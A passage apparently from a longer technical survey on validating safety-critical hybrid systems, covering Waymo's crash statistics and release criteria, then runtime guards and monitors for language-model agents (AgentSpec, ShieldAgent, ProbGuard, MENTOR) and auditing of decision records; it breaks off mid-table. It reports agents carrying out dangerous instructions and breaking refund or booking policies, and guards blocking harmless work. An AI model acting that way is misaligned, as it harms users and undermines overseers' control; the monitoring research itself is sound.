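In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate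 is no higher.

Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that two aerospace papers made this argument almost 25 years before RAND did.

### When earlier miles stop counting

A thousand passes through one crossing on the same sunny morning are closer to one trial than to a thousand, because whatever makes the first pass safe probably makes the others safe too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. Surprisingly, a few isolated failures can then allow the assessor's confidence to keep growing towards certainty, presumably because they are evidence that failures don't cluster.

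The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks, each version covers 40 million miles. Even if nobody dies while a version is in use, the upper bound on its death rate is 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate.

Some of the miles driven before a rule change may still be useful. Engineers can replay the recordings with the new rule and find where it would have changed the car's action. Any stretch of driving without such a change is still evidence. A retrained network is harder to deal with, because it may change almost every action slightly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it probably infeasible to rely on data from earlier versions of learned components, since nobody can explain how the new version differs. A new predictor can also change the effect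 of an unchanged rule, as in Waymo's school-bus fault.

Assessors can reduce the number of miles needed by counting other evidence, such as proofs and simulations, as prior confidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a few beliefs about the failure rate, then use the least favourable starting distribution that fits them. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), this cuts the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million, but the saving is only as reliable as the stated beliefs. A company can also expand in stages, using the record of a small fleet to justify a slightly larger one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites work that calls this "confidence bootstrapping" and offers a way to limit the risk during the expansion.

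### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Engineers can simulate a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone, and give the old and new software the same test. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The test covered only crashes that human drivers had, so it doesn't measure how often a learned driver might cause crashes that no human would.

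Most runs in random simulation contain only uneventful driving. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead, often using reinforcement learning. The search program controls whatever the car doesn't, such as pedestrians' movements and sensor noise. It gets a reward for making the car fail and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so it tends to find the most probable routes to a failure. For example, if a pedestrian who hesitates and then steps out can cause a crash, the search should favour that scenario over one in which a pedestrian sprints unusually fast from behind a lorry.

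A related method steers simulated traffic towards particular kinds of crash. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), sideswipes rose from about 1% of runs to 11–15%, and their pattern was closer to that of real crashes than the baseline's was.

Such percentages are not crash rates. Suppose a certain swerve happens once in 10,000 real encounters, but the search produces it in half of its runs, and the car crashes in 2% of the runs with a swerve. In real traffic, the swerve would cause 0.0001 × 0.02, or two crashes per million encounters. The 2% comes from the simulation, but the swerve's real frequency has to come from road data. A search may also find no failures because the simulator leaves out the problem.

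### Switching the parts off

A hybrid system allows more informative experiments than a single network does, because engineers can disable or replace one part at a time.

| Arrangement | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Policy with the check off | How often the policy causes danger by itself |
| Check with a deliberately bad policy | What share of dangerous actions the check stops |
| Rules with the true facts instead of the detectors' output | Mistakes in the rules themselves |
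| Everything on | Crashes and unnecessary stops |

Engineers can't simply multiply these results, because the policy and the check may fail at the same moments. Switching off the check also lets the policy reach situations it would never reach in service. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the check on and recording what the policy proposed before the check changed it.

*CoSel* (2026), a driving planner, has a component that calculates the probability that a planned path will lead to a collision. This component was tested separately in simulated towns not used to train the planner's predictor. Paths with a predicted risk of 35% led to collisions 24% of the time, so the component overestimated their risk. But the test used simple constant-speed paths. A planner that looks for low predicted risk will tend to pick paths whose risk the component underestimates, so the component could do worse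 on the paths the car actually takes.

*SAFER* (2026) tested its risk predictor, which predicts 1.6 seconds ahead, on 450 recorded collisions and 150 stretches of driving without one. It predicted the collision within that time but placed it later than it happened. A test that checked only whether it predicted a collision would have missed this error, and a fraction of a second matters a great deal when a car is braking.

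### Counting the rescues

A good overall record can hide a policy that is getting worse. Suppose the check stops 99% of dangerous proposals, and retraining triples the number of them. These are the expected results of a test with 100,000 decisions:

| | Dangerous proposals | Stopped by the check | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| New policy | 300 | 297 | 3 |

The difference between one failure and three could easily be luck. In about 20% of such tests, the new policy would fail at most once. But 297 interventions compared with 99 is far too large a difference to be luck. Engineers who record only failures might therefore approve the new policy, and would then depend on the check much more than before.

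The intervention rate is hard to interpret on its own. It can rise because the policy has become worse, because the check gives more false alarms or because the cars have moved to a harder city. It can fall because the check has started to miss unsafe actions. Each record should therefore include the proposed action, the reason for blocking it and the software versions, so that engineers can simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Waymo (2020) describes running such simulations after a human test driver takes over from the software, to separate takeovers that prevented a crash from those that were merely cautious.

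### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest body of field data on driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
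| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles, and excludes freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the "any reported injury" row, it also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

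Waymo's charts include 95% confidence intervals. The serious-injury result corresponds to about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The reductions are smaller for some types of crash. Rear-end injury crashes were 48% less common, and the difference in head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed (9 against an expected 13) was not statistically significant.

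Waymo's total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle the question of deaths. RAND's figure assumes a single unchanging system with no deaths, whereas Waymo pools all its software releases. Waymo also gives no separate result for deaths because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant one.

Waymo employees made this comparison, although the methods have been published in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. In *Rise of the machines*, an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years, companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often didn't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the crash descriptions and judged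 which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

There were 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

Estimates of the human crash rate vary widely with the benchmark. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the dense areas it serves, while the IIHS study uses uncorrected police reports from a region that includes Oakland. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes as injury crashes. Yet Waymo's overall injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers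 in its own comparison and 81% lower in the IIHS study, so the result is unlikely to come from one favourable benchmark.

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by a similar proportion. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Streetsblog (2026) considers human drivers far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a system "safe", since the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

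There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the streets they serve. That result reflects the learned driver, the validation layer, the remote staff and the restrictions on where the cars go, all working together. Crash counts also miss failures that don't cause a crash. When Waymo recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses, it knew of no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in any of these tables.

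### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Field data on new software arrive too late to inform the decision to release it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses before a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful an attack would be |
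| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
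| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Missing requirements and unresolved safety issues |
| Field safety | Problems that appear after release |

Waymo can compare its software's collision avoidance with that of a modelled driver who is sober and watching the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The predicted collision rate combines real and simulated events, including some from earlier software releases that Waymo considers still relevant.

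The expert responsible for each method reports its results to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the final decision and can attach conditions, such as a limit on total mileage, a gradual rollout or a ban on driving in dense fog. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which should make it harder to lower a target after seeing the results.

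Waymo doesn't publish the targets in this list, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular release met them. No criterion automatically takes priority over the others, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. That is fair, but it leaves a lot to the board's judgement. None of the criteria covers how often the validation layer overrules the learned driver, though Waymo says it also looks at other measures.

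Waymo published the criteria a few months before it released the software that drove past school buses. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies this analysis to safety-relevant updates, so the faulty release presumably passed a review that covered traffic rules.

### Joining a proof to test results

The twelve criteria also form the main branches of Waymo's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and links each smaller claim to evidence. Waymo assigns the writing to specialists who did not develop the methods being assessed, partly so that they will look for facts that would defeat a claim.

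A safety case can combine very different kinds of evidence. Suppose the main claim is that a car will almost never enter a crossing on red. Engineers could support it with these claims:

1. Whenever "red" is true in the software, the shield commands the brakes in time. A proof establishes this for every possible policy.
2. The detector misses at most one red light in 10,000. The evidence is a test with 30,000 independent approaches and no misses.
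3. The brakes fail to respond at most once in 100,000 commands. The evidence is 300,000 commands without a failure.
4. The tests represent the conditions in which the car will drive.
5. The car runs the same versions that the engineers proved and tested.

If the claims hold, the car enters on red at most 11 times in 100,000 approaches. Each of the two measured bounds has 95% confidence, so engineers can be at least 90% confident that both are right.

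The proof adds nothing to the total of 11, but it lets the engineers retrain the policy without repeating the other tests, unless the new policy changes what the camera sees. For example, a policy that follows lorries more closely will give the camera a different view of the lights, and the old detector results may no longer apply.

Dividing a target like this can also reduce the testing needed, because some intermediate events are much more common than crashes and so easier to measure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that the result may be invalid if engineers overlook dependencies between the parts.

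The weakest part of this argument is the fourth claim, which connects "red" in the proof to red lights on the road. Suppose that 1% of real approaches happen in low sun, and that the detector then misses 5% of red lights. That alone adds 50 failures per 100,000 approaches, more than four times the calculated limit, even though the proof is still valid. If the test had included low sun in the same proportion, the engineers would have expected about 15 misses in the 300 low-sun approaches, so they would get a clean result only if they had tested at other times of day.

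## Are language-model agents checked in the same way?

Some companies now use agents built on large language models for jobs such as customer service. These agents call software tools, for example to look up an order or send a refund. They can have the same three ingredients as the self-driving car. The policy is the language model, which developers train first to predict text and then partly by reinforcement learning. Its state is the conversation so far, and its actions are messages and tool calls. A rule engine checks each tool call before it runs, and another component estimates the risk that the agent will break a rule.

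The tool call is a convenient place for a check because it has a fixed structure, such as "refund, order 5821, $70". An ordinary program can compare these values with a rule exactly, which it can't do with a paragraph of text.

### One refund request

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a $70 kettle arrived broken. Under the shop's written policy (in the everyday sense of the word), the agent must look up an order before refunding it. No single refund may exceed $100, and no customer may receive more than $100 in refunds per month.

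The language model starts discussing the amount without looking up the order. In past conversations that reached this point, the agent's next step was to look up the order 40% of the time, to keep talking 50% of the time and to send the refund without looking 10% of the time. The risk x that it eventually sends a forbidden refund satisfies

x = 0.1 + 0.5x,

so x is 20%, twice the risk of the next step alone. The shop's limit is 15%, so the risk monitor adds a reminder to the model's input.

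The model then looks up the order and proposes a $70 refund. The rule engine confirms that the order belongs to the customer and that $70 is below the limit for one refund. But the customer has already received $60 this month, and the total would be $130, so the engine blocks the call. The agent can offer $40 or pass the case to a person.

The budget figures follow an example in *LEANGUARD* by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), whose software can search for a similar call that the rules allow. They have tried the search only on recorded refusals, where it found an allowed alternative for 88 of the 252 caused by the values in the call.

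### Why some rules need a memory

A limit on each refund doesn't limit their sum. Fifty refunds of $99 all comply with the $100 limit, but they add up to $4,950. To control the total, the engine has to store past refunds and check that

past refunds + proposed refund ≤ 100.

This is the same solution as adding a timer to a shield's state. The designer also has to decide what the total covers. If the engine keeps a separate total for each conversation, a customer can reset it by opening a new chat.

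Delays cause another problem. Suppose the agent sends a $60 refund and the payment service doesn't reply. If the engine counts only confirmed refunds, the total is still zero and the agent may send the $60 again. Sankar and colleagues therefore record each permitted call before it runs, and a call with an unknown outcome still counts against the budget.

### AgentSpec: trigger, condition, response

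Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. One of their examples is close to a refund:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to transfer money.
- **Condition:** the recipient is not a verified family member.
- **Response:** ask the user to approve the transfer.

The other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the language model reconsider. The conditions are ordinary program functions that can use the run's history, so a refund rule could add up earlier refunds if that history includes them.

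Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the category. With them, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving system that had broken traffic laws or got stuck in eight scenarios passed all eight with the rules.

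The third agent, which writes and runs code, received 750 risky instructions. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The paper's figure of over 90% seems to exclude two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the intended flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. Checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

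These results show that the rules work on known risks, since the researchers wrote them from descriptions of the risks in the tests. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples, and those rules stopped 87% of the risky code in new cases. For the household robot, the paper reports 95.56%, which it calls precision in one place and the share of risky cases stopped in another. It also reports 70.96% recall, which normally means the share of risky cases caught, so it is unclear how many the rules missed. One generated rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

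### ShieldAgent: rules with weights

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts with policy documents such as company handbooks. GPT-4o extracts the requirements and translates them into temporal logic, then splits vague rules and merges duplicates. One rule, from the handbook of the software company GitLab, forbids an agent to delete confidential data without the user's authorisation. The system groups the rules by action, so it has to check only the relevant group. When the agent proposes an action, models and other tools determine which of the rules' conditions are true.

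Extracted rules can be wrong, and some matter more than others. Chen and colleagues therefore give each rule a weight, learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions, and combine the rules in a probabilistic circuit. If A is the total weight of the rules satisfied by acting, and B is the total for not acting, then

P(act) = e^A / (e^A + e^B).

The system allows the action if P(act) exceeds P(not act) by at least a chosen threshold.

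Suppose a rule with weight 2 forbids refunds after 30 days, and a rule with weight 1 requires refunds for faulty goods. The broken kettle is 40 days old. Refunding it satisfies only the rule about faulty goods, so A is 1, B is 2 and P(act) is about 0.27. The difference is −0.46, so with a threshold of zero the system blocks the refund. If the weights were swapped, it would allow the refund. The probabilities here express how much each rule counts, whereas in Yang and colleagues' shields they describe uncertain facts.

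Chen and colleagues tested the system on 3,110 recorded runs of a web agent, half of which broke at least one rule. They compared it with GPT-4o given the whole policy in its prompt, GPT-4o checking each rule in turn, and GuardAgent, an earlier system that writes checking code. The table averages results from the two halves of the test, which used different methods to produce unsafe runs.

| Method | Accuracy | False alarms | Seconds per run |
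|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, rule by rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 32.5 |

Half a minute may be acceptable for a refund. But the system's accuracy on recordings overstates how well it controls a live agent. When it gave feedback to an agent working on six websites, the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from an average of 45% to 64%, so more than a third still broke a rule.

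### ProbGuard: predicting trouble from past runs

The risk monitor in the refund example works like the one in *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard counts how often each combination of facts follows another in past runs and builds a Markov chain from the counts. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

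Wang, Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, using 30 past runs for each task.

| Monitor | Unsafe rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor prevents most unsafe behaviour but also stops most of the work from getting done. Warning the model looks like a better compromise, although the robot still behaved unsafely in about one case in seven.

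In seven simulated driving scenarios, the monitor predicted every violation. With a threshold of 0.3 it gave no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, one of them 0.01 seconds before. With a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 75%. The calculation took about 100 milliseconds for driving and less than 50 for the household robot. Wang, Wei and colleagues compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec on overhead and the effort of writing rules, but don't give their safety rates side by side.

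Thirty runs are far too few for the household tasks. It would take between 530 and about 100,000 to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The guarantee would also assume that the chosen facts include everything relevant about the past. For example, a Markov chain that leaves out the total already refunded will assign the same risk to a customer's first and tenth refunds.

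### Translating prose into rules

A policy written for people is rarely precise enough for a program. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn an airline's and a shop's customer-service policies into rules, then used an ordinary program to check whether the rules could work with the available tools. The program found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action but also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never proceed. Another required the customer's confirmation just to check a flight's status.

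The program can repair or reject rules that can't work, but it can't check whether a workable rule matches the policy's meaning. Yu and colleagues therefore also replayed rules on recorded conversations. In a domain they used for development, this exposed a rule that blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful conversations.

With the final rules, 2.6% of the airline agent's changes to bookings and other data violated the policy, down from 66.3% without them. For the shop agent, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but succeeded more consistently when it repeated the same task. Much of its measured violation rate without the rules depends on the interpretation of one clause about the customer's confirmation. Under a more lenient reading, that rate was 36.8%.

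*PolicyGuard* (2026) instead leaves the policy in prose and has a language model check each call. This avoids the translation, but the check then relies on another model's judgement. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this design, simulated conversations took 74% longer on average, whereas their own rules run in microseconds.

### What remains of a classical shield

The drone's shield had a much easier job.

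| | Drone on a grid | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | A known cell | A conversation and the contents of databases |
| Actions | North or east | Any message, or a tool call with almost any values |
| Rules | Written in logic by an engineer | Translated from prose |
| Environment | A model of the wind | No reliable model of what customers will say |

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) recovers part of the classical method by modelling only what the rules mention. One example is a travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking and bans flights of less than 500 km. The program treats the environment as an opponent that can return any result, and finds the tool calls after which the agent could no longer be sure of complying, much as the drone's shield finds dangerous cells. Because a tool may reply in ordinary text, another language model labels the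 reply, for example as "under 500 km", and the shield applies that label exactly, even if it is wrong.

The shield also suggests a useful next step, since agents often repeat a blocked call. With GPT-5.4 mini, the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded rose from 34% to 61% on an airline test. On another test, with the open model Gemma 4, the share was 51% without a guard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. Anand and colleagues generated the AgentSpec rules with their own translation program. Labelling cost at most 1.2 cents per task. Anand and colleagues can't guarantee that the translation from the manual is correct.

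An exact guarantee is possible for tool calls. Sankar and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their engine allows a call only if the call and the recorded history satisfy the rules. The proof holds for any language model, so developers can retrain the model without redoing the proof. Proving something similar about the language model itself is much harder. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, call it intractable without significant abstraction.

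Sankar and colleagues tested the engine on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes how an agent in these tasks must either refuse a request or carry it out correctly. Five models made at least 33 forbidden changes without the engine and none with it. Average task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the engine explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 68.9% when the refusals were unexplained, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

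The proof assumes that every important call passes through the engine, that the database facts are correct and that the rules express the policy. Without the engine, a language model that judged the conversations against the full written policy flagged 9.7% of them. With the engine, it still flagged 6.5%. Some of these were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements missing from the formal rules, or false records that a customer had confirmed an action. A separate language model produced the confirmation records in the tests. These records can be wrong, just as a car's "pedestrian" label can, and a correct proof that relies on them won't reveal the error.

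The engine can thus guarantee that the recorded refunds stay within $100, but developers have to measure how often it identifies a confirmation correctly and whether the agent finishes its work. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure safe task completion, and that monitors such as AgentSpec and ProbGuard give guarantees for only one or a few steps.

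Other evaluations give mixed results. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), enforcing τ²-bench's policies, including rules about refunds, preserved task success and improved compliance. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. In a smaller experiment with a language model, its shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per harmless run. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the checks it tested on τ²-bench. It also notes that developers usually propose each enforcement system together with its own benchmark, so it is hard to tell from the published percentages which system works best.

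## What can an auditor reconstruct from the records?

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score each payment for fraud risk, and a rule sends payments that score 0.75 or more to a person for review. One payment scores 0.72 and goes through. Three weeks later the customer reports it as fraud, and an auditor has to find out why nobody reviewed it.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) uses these figures to show why the auditor needs more than the score. The model may have scored the payment badly, or the threshold may have been wrong for that type of payment. The model and threshold may also be mismatched. For example, if a retrained model gives slightly lower scores than the old one, a threshold that suited the old model will let more fraud through.

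### What the record must contain

A decision record needs enough detail to tell these explanations apart. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records. The table draws on both papers and uses made-up values.

| Entry | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with their sources and versions | $900; payment history as of 2 a.m. | Whether the data were correct and up to date |
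| Model version | Fraud model 14 | Which network produced the score |
| Score | 0.72 | How close the payment came to a review |
| Threshold and its origin | 0.75, chosen in March for model 12 | Whether anyone had tested it with this model |
| Rules evaluated | Blocked countries: no match; review threshold: no match | Whether another rule should have caught the payment |
| Method of combination | The rule decides, using the score | Which part had the last word |
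| Human override | None | Whether a person changed the result |
| Final action and time | Approved at 14:03:07 | What the system actually did |

The bank chose this threshold for a model it no longer uses, which suggests an explanation. Recording "none" in the override entry is useful because a missing entry could mean either that nobody intervened or that nobody logged the intervention.

Full records take up a lot of space. Solozobov estimates 5 to 20 kilobytes for a full record and 200 to 500 bytes for a minimal one. For a bank with 10 million payments a day, that is 50 to 200 gigabytes a day for full records and 2 to 5 for minimal ones. Solozobov therefore suggests minimal records for routine decisions and fuller ones for decisions that exceed a risk threshold or are flagged for another reason. But the payment that scored 0.72 might count as routine, and a minimal record leaves out the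 score, the threshold and the model version. The frauds that the system misses could therefore have the least detailed records. A bank could reduce this problem by also keeping full records for scores just below the threshold and for a random sample of the rest.

Protecting personal data can leave another gap in the records. Solozobov recommends storing the data as hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from it. An auditor who has a copy of a customer's payment history can check it against the stored hash to see whether the model used that exact version. But the auditor can't recover the history from the hash, so if the bank has overwritten the original, nobody can rerun the model on it.

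### When the model and the rules log separately

In many hybrid systems, the rule engine and the software that runs the model keep separate logs. Solozobov looked at more than 25 logging formats and found none that covered all of the model, the rules, human overrides and the links between systems. The closest, the log of the open-source rule engine Open Policy Agent, omits the model's version and the origin of its inputs.

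Suppose the model scored the payment twice, giving 0.78 at first and 0.72 after an update to the customer's data. The model's log contains both scores, while the rule engine's log contains only "below threshold, approve". The rule engine worked correctly if it received 0.72, but it has a bug if it received 0.78. Even if both logs are accurate, the auditor can't tell which score the rule engine received unless it also stored that score or an identifier for the scoring run.

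The logs may also be kept for different lengths of time. If the bank deletes the model's log after 14 days, an auditor who starts work three weeks after a decision will find only the rule engine's log. The people who could supply the missing information often work in different departments, with data scientists responsible for the model and compliance staff for the rules.

### Authentic records and successful replays

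Even with a complete record, the auditor still has four separate questions:

1. Is the record authentic?
2. Can the auditor replay the decision?
3. Which part determined the outcome?
4. Would another input have changed it?

A hash chain helps with authenticity. The system calculates each record's hash from its contents and the previous record's hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ).

If someone later changes the score from 0.72 to 0.62, the hashes for that record and every record after it no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the bank should regularly store a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

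An authentic record can still contain bad data. Solozobov gives the example of a payment that should score 0.85 but scores 0.62 because the customer's history is out of date. The record correctly stores what the model received. Because the payment passes, it produces no review or case file, and nothing distinguishes its record from those of thousands of harmless payments.

To replay a decision, the auditor needs the same inputs, model, rules and settings. This is fairly easy for a fraud model that always gives the same score for the same input. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating failures of language-model agents, also saves the random seed, the sampling settings and every response from a tool. The replay uses the saved responses instead of calling the tools again, so it doesn't repeat actions such as sending a refund. If exact reproduction is impossible, the design calls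 for replaying the decision many times and reporting the result as a range.

A replay should be checked against the steps of the original run as well as its final action. *DNative-Twin* (2026), which replays business decisions such as purchases, counts two runs as materially different if both approve a purchase but one skips a required review. *Faramesh* (2026) replays only the rule layer, not the agent's reasoning. This needs only the stored record and can show whether different rules would have allowed the action, but not why the agent proposed it.

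A perfect replay of the payment would again produce a score of 0.72 and an approval, even if the model was unfit for the job.

### Changing one part at a time

To find out what the outcome depended on, the auditor can rerun the decision with one component or input changed and everything else the same. Suppose the reruns give these results:

| Change | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | Approved |
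| Threshold of 0.70 | 0.72 | Review |
| Previous model | 0.78 | Review |
| Up-to-date payment history | 0.85 | Review |
| Amount of $950 instead of $900 | 0.73 | Approved |

Changing any one of the threshold, the model or the old history would have led to a review, but the reruns don't show which of them was a mistake. To judge that, the auditor needs a standard, such as a bank rule that payment histories must be less than an hour old. A threshold of 0.70 would have caught this payment, but it might also have sent thousands of harmless ones to review.

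Changing one part at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the bank exempts trusted payees from review, and someone wrongly marked this payee as trusted. If the auditor updates only the history, the payment scores 0.85 but passes because of the exemption. If the auditor removes only the exemption, the payment still scores 0.72 and passes. Making both changes sends it to review.

*AUDITA* (2026) describes the same problem with two planners that each give a robot an unsafe plan. Replacing one leaves the other's plan in place, so the auditor has to replace both. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), which applies this kind of analysis to robots, uses a measure called the degree of responsibility. It is 1 for a part whose change alone would have prevented the failure, 1/2 for a part with one backup, and 1/11 for a part with ten. The old history and the exemption would each get 1/2. (This measures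 causal influence, not blame.)

The number of combinations to test grows quickly, since 20 components have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *HANSARD* therefore limits the search and, when it finds nothing, reports only that no cause was found within that limit, "never exoneration".

With language-model agents, the outcome may also change by chance from one run to the next. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset of agent failures in which running the agent again fixed 6.90% of the failures. If an auditor replaces a component and the next run succeeds, the success could therefore be due to chance. To tell, the auditor has to compare many runs with the replacement against many without it.

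An auditor can also look for patterns across many failures. *SETA* (2026) measures how strongly each component's errors are associated with failures of the whole system. Engineers can use this to decide where to look first, but a component may score highly because it passes on an earlier error that no check caught. The method comes close to identifying causes only if the checks on each component are nearly complete.

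There is some evidence that software can find a faulty component in a driving system. The tool in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) identified the faulty component in every benchmark case. But the researchers built each case around a real bug or a fault they had inserted, so there was a known fault to find. The Tempe crash would be a harder test, because it involved several design choices that were each defensible on their own.

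For inputs that vary continuously, such as speeds or amounts of money, the size of the change matters too, because almost any decision will change if an input changes enough. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes into account how large a change would have avoided the failure, and tests it on neural controllers in two driving simulators. In the fraud example, an auditor would learn more from finding that one missing transfer kept the score below 0.75 than from finding that a payment of $90,000 would have gone to review.

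### Six properties that don't imply one another

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, September 2026) tests whether a system that passes one kind of audit also passes others. It uses two small standard tasks. In CartPole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. In Acrobot, the policy chooses among three actions to swing up an arm with two joints. Liu trained eight networks on each task, using a different random seed for each.

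A program then described each network with rules. It divided every measurement, such as the pole's angle, into four ranges, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible conditions for CartPole and 4⁶ = 4,096 for Acrobot. It wrote a rule for a condition if, during training, the network had chosen the same action there at least eight times and at least 70% of the time.

| Property | What Liu checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
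| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and replays exactly | Passed on both tasks |
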